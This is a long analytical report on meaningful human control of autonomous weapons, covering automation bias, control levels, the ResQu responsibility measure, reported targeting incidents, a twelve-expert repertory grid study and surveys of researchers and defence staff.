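Adding a person improves accuracy only when the machine alone is right less than about 80% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time, adding the person lowers accuracy to about 83%, because they correct half of the machine's mistakes but introduce more new ones than they correct. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An army that thinks hitting a civilian is far worse than missing a target could still want the person, provided the person's mistakes are mostly holding fire when they should have fired.

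People probably check a reliable machine less carefully than an unreliable one. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Sharkey's levels

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) uses human-factors research to judge the five levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted. Sharkey distinguishes slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, someone thinking fast may see a man firing a rifle as hostile and miss the wolf among his goats.

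| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a program's list of targets | Acceptable if they can deliberate properly, but a ranked list encourages them to take the top one |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable because of automation bias |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable because it leaves no room for doubt |
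| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

The radar munition is at Sharkey's level 5. Its crew could argue for level 1 if they had studied one particular radar and only that radar used the signature. But Sharkey also requires awareness of the target area at the time of the attack and a way to stop the attack quickly, and the crew has neither. A radio link with a 15-second veto would only raise the munition to level 4. To reach level 3, it would have to circle until somebody approved the dive.

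Some of the evidence against level 3 comes from an experiment by Mary Cummings, the engineer who favours certification before use. People assigned targets to Tomahawk missiles in flight, and those who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This shows a danger of level 3, but a fair comparison would also count the cases where the computer was right.

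Sharkey uses the Patriot accidents to illustrate the danger of level 4, where a person has only a short time to veto an attack. The Tornado accident fits level 3 better, because the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. Unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini, Sharkey makes no exception for defences such as a ship's gun that has three seconds to stop a missile.

### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a person contributes to the outcome. For a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, their formula is:

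Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is the outcome, either an attack or no attack. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures its uncertainty in bits. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the classification. The result is 0 if the classification determines the outcome and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows it equally often whichever label it gives. Attack and no attack are then equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If the operator follows the machine in a share *a* of cases, the formula becomes:

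Resp(*Z*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

| How often the operator follows the machine | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

An operator who overrules the machine once in ten cases therefore scores less than half. Douer and Meyer also calculated that a perfectly rational operator would score below 0.2 if the machine were more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, because such an operator would usually follow the machine. The score rises if the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of mistake is. In some set-ups, a person in the loop and a person on the loop get the same score, because both have the same information and the final say.

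The number measures influence, not the quality of decisions. An operator who studies every case for ten minutes and agrees with the machine 99% of the time scores 0.08, as does one who agrees equally often without looking. An operator who decides by coin toss gets the maximum score of 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the machine's recommendation still predicts the operator's decision.

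Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time, and that their weapon example also leaves out stress, training and workload. The model assumes an operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and makes the best use of that knowledge. In this simple form, it also doesn't count earlier decisions. Even if its commander had spent a week choosing a safe search area, the munition would score 0 for every strike, because nobody can intervene after it matches a signal. The score doesn't measure legal or moral responsibility either. Douer and Meyer worry that an operator could take the full legal blame for an outcome they hardly influenced.

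### An officer who approves targets in seconds

Suppose a program sends an officer 30 targets an hour, each with a picture, a location, a label such as "command post" and a confidence score. She looks at each one for ten seconds and clicks "approve". Formally, she decides on every strike, so the system has a human in the loop.

A proper check might mean finding out how old the picture is, comparing it with a newer one and asking whether civilians now use the building. If that takes six minutes, 30 targets an hour would take three hours to check. She can check only ten of them in that hour and must delay the other 20 or let them through unchecked. If her commander wants all 30, she will probably let them through.

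The ten seconds alone do not prove that she lacks control. If her colleagues have already spent days studying each target, as the headquarters staff had for Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, a quick final signature may be reasonable. A researcher could find out by slipping known errors into her queue, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. If she caught almost none, her approval would be a weak safeguard.

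It is hard to establish how closely real operations resemble this case. Israel used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, and according to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the controversial strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cite only one newspaper investigation for this, so it remains uncertain how long operators spent on each decision.

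An American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database did not reflect the change. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a separate system. With Palantir's Maven Smart System software, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

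Psychologists would call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so its fairly reassuring results may not apply to a case like Minab.

These accounts come from unnamed officials. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data. Former officials blamed people and stale data rather than AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Both explanations could be right, because stale data may have caused the error and too much trust in the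 software may have kept people from catching it.

The drop from hours to minutes was in the time it took to prepare lists. The published accounts do not establish how long anyone spent approving the strike on the school. Maven was also not acting as an autonomous weapon, since people chose the target and launched the missiles.

### Would better screens and training help?

The usual reply to these findings is that armies can design better interfaces and train people to use them. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agrees that both are essential. Operators need to see what a system is doing and be able to override it. But she cautions that dashboards meant to explain an AI's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken control.

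Small design choices can have large effects. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a test in which pilots chose an alternative airport. In one scenario, the AI favoured an airport that the researchers thought pilots should avoid. One of eight pilots chose it without AI support, compared with three, four and six out of eight with three different AI displays. The groups were so small that the differences among the AI displays could easily be chance. Many pilots also found red highlights hard to ignore, even when they judged the highlighted problem was not critical.

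One sensible change would be to hide the machine's answer until the operator has recorded their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgement. Another is to add a second check. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that after the Minab strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some. But staff who once expected Maven to catch old data may now rely on it even more, although they would have better reason to do so than before.

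Training may help people adjust their trust. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. The civilians made almost no distinction. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on a blog hosted by the ICRC, says that training could reduce uncritical trust but that operators probably can't form an accurate mental picture of how an AI system works. Puscas points out that systems that keep learning also require new kinds of training.

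People do not always defer to machines. *Robots in the moral loop* is a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military. No participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several said that a computer does not understand morality. However, these are self-reports, and people may not notice their own automation bias. They may also be more sceptical of a machine's ethical advice than of its factual claims, such as that a building is a barracks.

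Others reply that people without such aids make terrible mistakes too. The Vincennes is a strong example, because the crew would have done better to believe their computer. The loss of the two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994 is another. A fair test would compare people alone, machines alone and people working with machines, on the same task and under the same pressure.

Armies have published little evidence of this kind. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not show that the AI caused the increase, since the strikes may also have changed in other ways.

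Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that these casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because an army that doesn't check cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

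## What happened when twelve experts judged the same eight systems?

The radar munition and the face-recognition drone both come from a study in which experts from several fields compared the same eight systems. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, 2025) reports that the twelve experts interviewed described the systems in very different terms. Even when several of them used the same term, they often disagreed about how it applied.

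Three of the twelve experts were philosophers, four were human-factors specialists, four were engineers or AI researchers, and one came from the military. None was a lawyer, although the paper counts law among the fields that study human control. All twelve were from Australia or the Netherlands and had more than ten years of relevant experience. The interviews took place between March and May 2024 and lasted about two hours each.

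### The eight systems

Each expert received a sheet of photographs for every system, and an interviewer read out a short description.

| System | What the experts heard about the people involved |
|---|---|
| Car | A trained and licensed driver steers it, on roads with lanes, signs and speed limits |
| Reaper drone | A pilot and a sensor operator control it over live video, perhaps from thousands of kilometres away |
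| Anti-radar loitering munition | An operator enters a radar signature, and nobody can control the weapon after take-off |
| Anti-personnel mini-drone | An operator uploads a picture of a face, and nobody can control the weapon after launch |
| Language-model robot | A user types any instruction, from recovering soldiers to firing weapons |
| Robot teammate | Soldiers work with a robot that takes initiative and behaves like a lower-ranked soldier |
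| Cyber-attack agent | Specialists release a virus that acts only on one specific kind of computer, and cannot call it back |
| "Cogwar" agent | A user tells the software to spread false stories on social media, and it learns to persuade people better |

The cyber-attack agent resembles Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The teammate came with a clip from the film *Terminator*, and the mini-drone is from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which swarms of such drones assassinate political opponents. An expert who remembered *Slaughterbots* may have found it hard to judge the drone separately from the people who use it in the film.

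The experts also had a diagram of a socio-technical system, meaning a machine together with the people, training, rules and surroundings involved in its use. The interviewers did not explain the diagram in depth. They wanted it to encourage the experts to consider more than the machine itself.

### How a repertory grid works

The interviews used the repertory grid, a method that the psychologist George Kelly developed in the mid-twentieth century. *Using repertory grids as a tool for mixed methods research* (Hadley and Grogan, 2022) explains that Kelly wanted his clients to express how they saw the world without too much influence from his own views. The interviewee looks at three examples, decides which two are alike, and explains what they share and how the third differs. The answer gives a construct, which is a contrast between two poles in the interviewee's own words. The interviewee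 then rates every example on that construct, from 1 at one pole to 5 at the other, and moves on to another set of three.

Suppose an expert is comparing the car, the Reaper and the radar munition. She might pair the car with the Reaper because a person controls both throughout, whereas control of the munition ends at launch. Her construct would then run from continuous control (1) to prior control (5), and she would rate all eight systems on it. Another expert might just as sensibly pair the Reaper with the munition because both are military and the car is civilian, which would produce a different construct.

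A questionnaire would have been quicker, but the researchers would have had to decide beforehand which differences mattered, which was what they were trying to find out. The method's main drawback is the time it takes. *Advancing Mixed Methods Research through the Repertory Grid Technique* (Hadley and Hadley, 2025) also lists the difficulty of using it with large and diverse groups as a limitation.

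Van Diggelen and colleagues added one construct of their own to every grid, rated from "morally permissible" (1) to "morally wrong" (5). After the ratings, they asked the experts why they thought some systems were wrong and others permissible.

### One expert's grid

The authors published part of one expert's grid, without giving the person's field. The table shows five of its seven constructs.

| System | Morally permissible (1) to wrong (5) | Continuous (1) to prior control (5) | High (1) to low situational awareness (5) | High (1) to low moral sensitivity (5) | Narrow (1) to broad context of use (5) |
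|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reaper drone | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Anti-radar munition | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Face-recognition drone | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Language-model robot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot teammate | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyber-attack agent | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cogwar agent | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

This expert thought that people control the munition and the face-recognition drone at the same moment, before launch. Yet the expert rated the munition nearly as acceptable as the car, and the drone as wrong as the scale allowed. The timing of control cannot explain this difference. The expert also rated the drone's context of use as much broader and its moral sensitivity as much higher, and either may have mattered more.

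In the situational awareness column, the car and the Reaper score low, although a driver can see the road and the Reaper's crew have live video. The drone that nobody watches scores high. These ratings make more sense if the expert meant how much the *machine* perceives, since a car and a remotely piloted aircraft leave most of the perceiving to people. Human-factors researchers normally use the phrase for the operator's grasp of events, so if this reading is right, someone who saw only the label would have misunderstood the expert.

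### Few constructs in common

The twelve experts produced 156 constructs, an average of 13 each. Many were similar ideas in different words, so one researcher proposed groups, another refined them, and they repeated this until they agreed. They put 111 of the constructs into 17 groups. Another 26 were each mentioned by only one expert, such as whether a military has an established doctrine for the system. The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear and the expert had probably found a better term elsewhere in the interview.

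| Shared construct | From 1 to 5 | Times named | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-physical to physical effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous to set-and-forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual to physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard to easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop to out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
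| Military status | Military to civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
| Situation awareness | Human needs much to human needs little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Distance from operator to system | Close to far | 6 | 0.7 |
| Command abstraction | Precise to open instructions | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal to lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive to sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Little to much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
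| Team membership | Part of the team to not part of it | 3 | 2.1 |
| Regulation | Low to high | 3 | 0.6 |
| Predictability of surroundings | Predictable to unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Abortability | Always to a very limited window | 2 | 0.6 |

None of these came from all twelve experts. At least one expert never mentioned autonomy, which has 16 mentions only because some of the others described it in more than one way.

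The study measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of constructs two people share by the number of different constructs they name between them. If one expert names autonomy, timing, trust and lethality, and another names autonomy, training and regulation, they share one construct out of six different ones, so their index is 1/6, or about 0.17. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

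The average index across the 66 pairs of experts was 0.1755. If two experts each named ten constructs, an index of this size would mean they shared about three. The authors call the overlap limited, but they knew of no other repertory grid study that had used this measure, so they could not say whether the figure is unusually low.

Part of the gap may come from the procedure. Eight systems can form 56 different sets of three, and the authors describe their method as selecting the sets at random. If each expert worked through ten sets, two experts would on average have had only about two in common. An expert who never compared the car with two weapons had less reason to mention military status, even if they thought it was important. The index, which measures differences in the experts' answers, therefore probably overstates how much their views differ.

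Accountability is missing from the shared list, although lawyers and philosophers care about it a great deal. It may be among the 26 constructs that only one person named, or in the group that was set aside. The method may also have discouraged experts from raising it, because they had to say how two systems differed from a third, and a concern that applies to all eight would not help them do that. A lawyer might still have raised it, since the same munition can have a clear chain of command in one army and none in another.

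The experts mentioned some parts of a socio-technical system more often than others, although the paper describes their constructs as evenly spread. The mentions add up to 35 for interaction between people and machines, 27 for technology, 24 for context, 16 for the human and only 9 for the organisation. Ekelhof, who located control in the whole targeting organisation, would probably have expected the organisation to be mentioned more often.

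### Agreement on a word, disagreement on its use

The last column of the table measures how far the ratings differed when several experts used the same construct. For each system, the authors took the standard deviation of the ratings, which is larger when they are further apart. They then averaged the results over the eight systems:

disagreement = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₈) / 8

Here *s*₁ is the standard deviation for the car, *s*₂ for the Reaper, and so on. If three experts rate the training that the Reaper requires as 4, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 0.6. If their ratings are 1, 3 and 5, the standard deviation is 2.

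If everybody had picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, with between three and 16 ratings per system, the score would have been about 1.3 to 1.4, a comparison the paper does not give. Trust, training and moral sensitivity all scored 1.4, so the experts agreed on them no better than chance. Autonomy, the construct that came up most often, was also one of the most contested, with an only slightly better score of 1.3.

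The experts agreed much more about when people exercise control, partly because the interviewers had told them all that the munition could not be controlled after take-off. Whether a system is physical or lethal was usually just as clear from the description, but the experts had not been told how easy a system would be to trust. The agreement about timing is still encouraging for anyone who wants a common vocabulary, because the timing of control matters to every field and is fairly easy to establish.

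The high scores are easier to understand if one asks what each word could refer to:

- *Trust.* The munition may be easy to trust because it does only one thing, or hard to trust because nobody can stop it.
- *Training.* An operator can quickly learn to enter a signature, but needs much longer to learn what else might transmit it.
- *Moral sensitivity.* The expert whose grid the authors published gave the car the lowest possible score, while somebody thinking of fatal accidents might give it a high one. In an earlier chapter, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, defined a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy. By that definition even an unarmed surveillance drone raises moral questions.
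- *Team membership.* The Reaper's operators certainly work in a team, but the aircraft is arguably just their equipment.

These are possible readings, but the paper does not report which ones the experts had in mind. Team membership had by far the highest score, 2.1. With only three ratings for each system, the maximum is about 2.3, which requires two ratings at one end of the scale and one at the other. To reach 2.1, the ratings must have run from 1 to 5 on at least five of the eight systems. Vagueness alone would not normally produce this. It looks more as if one person's scale ran in the opposite direction from the others', either because they meant something different by "team" or because of a coding mistake. The paper reports correcting for reversed scales.

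A score based on three or four ratings can shift a lot if one rating changes. The researchers also considered the ratings as well as the words when they grouped the constructs, so constructs with similar ratings were presumably more likely to end up in the same group. That would make the experts seem to agree more than they did.

### The moral ratings

The experts were not asked to rate how much control people have over each system. The moral rating comes closest, but it measures something different, since a Reaper crew can have complete control of a strike that is plainly wrong.

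On average, the experts judged the cogwar agent the most wrong, closely followed by the face-recognition drone. Opinions differed widely on all the systems, but most experts agreed that the cogwar agent was highly immoral because it targets large numbers of citizens, has very unpredictable results and affects how people think. "You cannot mess with someone's brain!" one of them said. The agent kills nobody directly, so the experts were not ranking the systems by how deadly they are.

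The experts disagreed about the language-model robot and the robot teammate. Some found them more acceptable because working as a team keeps people closely involved in decisions. Others objected that a user can give such a robot very broad instructions, which may hide how immoral the resulting action is. Both groups were responding to the robots' ability to take orders in ordinary language. Hepworth and colleagues would side with the first group, since they want officers to command machines by stating a purpose. The second group's objection is close to the ICRC's concern about unpredictable effects.

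The experts also disagreed about whether the radar munition and the face-recognition drone are fundamentally different. Some thought the drone's face recognition was so unreliable that using it would be highly immoral. Others saw no fundamental difference between the two weapons. A principal component analysis of all the ratings helps to explain how both views are possible. This method compresses many ratings into a few dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as it can. The first two dimensions captured 70% of the variation, and the munition and the drone lay close together when plotted on them. Overall, the experts described the two weapons in similar ways but judged the drone more harshly.

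Two of the three interviewers had taken a side on this question in another paper. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns of control:

| Pattern | Example | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | A small reconnaissance drone with one operator | Awareness of the current situation |
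| Distributed real-time control | The Reaper and its crew | Awareness that the group shares |
| Prior control | The Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition | The ability to imagine what may happen after launch |
| Goal-based control | The *Slaughterbots* drone | The same, and an understanding of how the machine turns a goal into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | Soldiers and robots searching a house | Justified trust, which grows over time |

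They argue that the Harpy can be under meaningful human control because its operator gives it detailed instructions, has to think only two hours ahead and does not use it in cities. They consider a picture of a face a looser instruction. The drone's operator would need to know whether it would attack a man surrounded by bystanders, how it would treat people who look like him, and what it would do if it could not see his face clearly. They think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so they judge the drone unethical and not controllable enough.

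Their conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between detailed instructions and a loose goal supports it only weakly. Both weapons attack whatever matches the pattern their operator loaded, and neither checks for bystanders, according to the descriptions the experts heard. The practical differences support the conclusion better. Faces may be easier to confuse than radar signatures, and the drone will usually have to look for its target among other people. But these differences depend on the equipment and the place. A munition searching a crowded port for a signature that several ships share could be less predictable than a very accurate drone over an isolated camp. An expert who sees no fundamental difference between the two weapons can still reasonably object to most uses of the drone and accept most uses of the munition.

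Many of the experts said they needed more context, such as how an algorithm had been tested and under what conditions an army would use it, so some of their disagreement may have come from imagining different circumstances. One expert may have pictured the munition over open sea and another over a town, because the description didn't include the setting. Describing each system once in each setting would have made it easier to separate moral disagreement from different assumptions about the facts.

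Van Diggelen had already met a similar difficulty in the 2023 chapter. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue there that people must make all the moral decisions, but that a machine may carry out decisions people have already made. They think a guided torpedo only carries out a decision. They are less sure about a naval mine, very like the radar munition, that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship. They conclude that the boundary between making a decision and carrying it out is unclear, and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders. The interviews suggest that experts will often disagree about this.

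### From constructs to a design map

The study also sorts the shared constructs into a three-layer map for engineers to use. Functional requirements come from the problem or from what the users want. Design requirements are the engineer's choices, and derived requirements follow from those choices. Lines between the layers show what depends on what.

One such chain starts with visibility. A force that wants to stay hidden must keep its radio signals to a minimum. The system then needs more autonomy, because its operators cannot keep sending it instructions. The operators then no longer have to follow events in real time, so they need less situation awareness. A designer who follows the lines can see early on that a request for secrecy will change what the operator does.

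The last step of this chain needs care because a crew that cannot intervene must still foresee what might happen after launch. In the paper on patterns of control, van Diggelen and colleagues call this foresight "anticipatory awareness" and say much less is known about it than about ordinary situation awareness. An engineer who used the map to justify giving the crew less information would make control worse.

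The map contains 15 requirements: six functional, six design and three derived. The researchers do not explain what happened to the other two of the 17 shared constructs, and visibility is not among the 17. They sorted the constructs themselves and acknowledge that some could fit in more than one layer. Ratings of eight systems also cannot establish that secrecy leads to autonomy, although that claim is a sensible engineering argument.

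The eight systems differed a great deal in their average ratings on the six design requirements, and the researchers took this as a sign that designers have plenty of freedom. This is weak evidence, as they partly recognise, because they had chosen diverse systems and asked the experts to name differences. The map of these ratings is best used as a checklist of topics for a first meeting between engineers and officers, such as how precise commands should be. It does not show what level of precision is enough.

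### What the study shows about disciplines

Van Diggelen and colleagues set out to learn how experts from different disciplines understand human control. They conclude that the debate is "messy" because terms lack a coherent meaning across disciplines, and they recommend a shared vocabulary. Their results show that these twelve experts used different terms, but not that the differences follow disciplinary lines, because no table or figure breaks the results down by discipline. They acknowledge that the experts they chose may hold very different views from their peers.

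The same data could give some indication of whether discipline shapes how people think about control. If it does, pairs of experts from the same field should have a higher average Jaccard index than pairs from different fields. Of the 66 pairs, 15 are from the same field: three pairs of philosophers, six of human-factors specialists and six of engineers or AI researchers. The other 51 cross fields. The paper gives only the average for all 66. The researchers had also promised the experts anonymity, and a separate result for the military would have revealed one person's answers.

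That person had to represent the whole profession. A larger military group might have raised concerns about workload, as soldiers did in an earlier exercise. For the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers said that meaningful human control was important, but not if it meant more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's actions. "Task load" appears in the one grid published from the later study, but not among the 17 shared constructs. However, the soldiers had just carried out the mission, while the twelve experts were looking at photographs, so the difference may come more from the task than the profession.

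## Can these studies show that a person's field explains a judgement?

These studies cannot yet show that a person's field explains their judgement. Researchers would have to ask enough people from each field the same question about the same weapons, and find that people in the same field answer more alike than people in different fields. The twelve-expert study presented the same eight systems to everyone, but it had only three or four people from each of its main fields. Other researchers have questioned many more people, but mostly from one profession at a time and about different things.

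### AI researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of the 3,030 researchers they had emailed (17%) answered at least part of the survey. One question was whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military. It defined these as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Similar questions covered two other uses of AI:

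| Use of AI | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Each person saw only two of the three questions, so at most about 350 people answered the one about weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that 42% of those who opposed work on weapons said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took it up, and that this group made up 31% of all researchers. These figures imply that about 74% opposed the work at least somewhat. Threatening to resign is easy in a survey, but some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition the year before against their company's part in Project Maven, an American military project to analyse images with AI.

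We can learn much less from the survey about human control. A researcher might oppose the work because they distrust the army that would get the weapon. Respondents who worked in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. Another researcher might fear an arms race but think that a good abort button gives people adequate control of the weapon. The answers also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so AI researchers may think differently now.

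### Dutch defence staff and online civilians

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave people a story about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul. The drone detects a speeding car with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as an insurgent. Its attack kills everyone in the car and five children playing near the road. Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random. In one, a human operated the drone, and in another, the drone was autonomous. The third added that the autonomous drone had weighed the pros and cons of several options before it attacked.

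The researchers gave the story to 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and to 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Defence staff | Online civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 with an operator, 24 and 28 when autonomous | 29 to 31 in every version |
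| The drone's actions worry me | 53 with an operator, 67 and 72 when autonomous | 58 with an operator, 66 and 70 when autonomous |
| The drone can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 with an operator, 30 in both autonomous versions | 40 to 43 in every version |
| The drone is to blame | 23 with an operator, 15 and 18 when autonomous | 29 with an operator, 49 and 50 when autonomous |

The last row is the most surprising. Defence staff blamed the drone less when it was autonomous, and civilians blamed it much more. Verdiesen and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the two groups directly. The defence staff were Dutch and heard about the survey from colleagues, while the civilians were Mechanical Turk workers, who are mostly American, and took part for money. Any of these differences could have affected the answers, so we can't conclude that the groups disagreed because of their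 professions, for example because people who work with weapons see them as tools that cannot be guilty.

Comparing staff within the ministry is fairer, as 149 of the participants were military and 90 were civilian employees. Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, the master's thesis behind the article, compared how strongly the two groups saw the drone as an agent that thinks, sets goals and acts freely. She had expected military staff to see an autonomous weapon as just a tool, but they did not. The two groups gave similar answers for two versions of the story. In the version where the drone weighs its options, military staff saw considerably more agency in it than their civilian colleagues did.

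That result is only weak evidence. If a researcher makes three independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Verdiesen could not explain the difference and advises caution.

### Interviews with military experts

*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Tartu in Estonia, combines six focus groups of ordinary citizens with in-depth interviews of military experts. The citizens and the experts both discussed how machines and people make life-and-death decisions, and who would be responsible for a war crime. Their views date from 2021.

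The dissertation's comparison of experts and laypeople is limited because the two groups differed in more than expertise. The citizens talked with each other, so one person's remark could prompt or silence another's, whereas the experts answered alone. Pekarev also interpreted the citizens' transcripts using a theory of how societies make sense of unfamiliar things, but the experts' transcripts using military ethics. One of his research questions was where the two groups' opinions converge, which is reasonable to ask but encourages a search for similarities.

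For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people in operational, legal and technical roles around the Dutch army to find out whether a framework for human oversight that Verdiesen had helped to develop would work in practice. The framework covers governance, the people who use a weapon and the technology, before, during and after use. Schipper found that the law of war and clear lines of responsibility are deeply rooted in the army's culture, but that autonomous weapons expose three weak points. Thorough legal reviews before use may not be feasible, the weapons cannot reliably meet the law's requirements when the army delegates targeting to them, and it becomes harder to hold people accountable afterwards. The framework helped to locate these gaps but did not show how to close them.

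In Schipper's study, unlike the larger surveys, people from several fields spoke about the same army. But the sample was eleven people in three kinds of role, an average of fewer than four per role, and Schipper was testing a framework rather than comparing lawyers with engineers.

### Why the numbers do not add up to a comparison

The participants in these studies answered different questions, so their results are a poor basis for ranking the professions from most to least worried.

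| Study | Who took part | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Whether researchers in their country should develop the weapons |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | Defence staff, online civilians | One strike that had already killed five children |
| Pekarev | Citizens, military experts | What autonomous weapons may mean for decisions and responsibility |
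| Schipper | People in and around the Dutch army | Whether an oversight framework would work there |

One person could, without contradiction, strongly oppose building such weapons, give the Mosul drone 30 out of 100 for trust, and tell Schipper that the Dutch army takes the law very seriously. The experiment with West Point cadets doesn't help either, because the cadets identified aircraft rather than judging how much control a weapon needs.

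### Who takes part

Even with a common questionnaire, researchers must decide whom to count as an expert. Zhang and colleagues required only a paper at one of two conferences, so a machine translation researcher who had never thought about targeting would qualify. Verdiesen interviewed six experts who knew the subject well, including two Dutch officers and several people with prominent public positions on autonomous weapons. One of them, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, also co-authored the machine learning survey. Strict criteria select people who understand the weapons but have often already taken a side, while looser ones bring in more typical members of a profession, many of whom may be considering the question for the first time.

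Some fields or parts of fields may be missing or under-represented. The twelve-expert study had no lawyers. One of Schipper's three weak points concerns the legal review of new weapons, which a panel without lawyers could easily overlook. The machine learning survey probably under-represents engineers who build products, because many of them rarely publish at academic conferences. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents.

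How a survey is distributed also affects who answers it. Verdiesen emailed about 40 military colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. She was not allowed to collect email or IP addresses, so she could not tell whether someone had answered twice or whether the link had left the ministry. The three versions of the story also had unequal groups, with 96 people reading about the plain autonomous drone and 64 about the drone with an operator. Some people may have expected a survey about autonomous weapons and given up when they read about a drone with an operator, although a software fault could also explain the gap.

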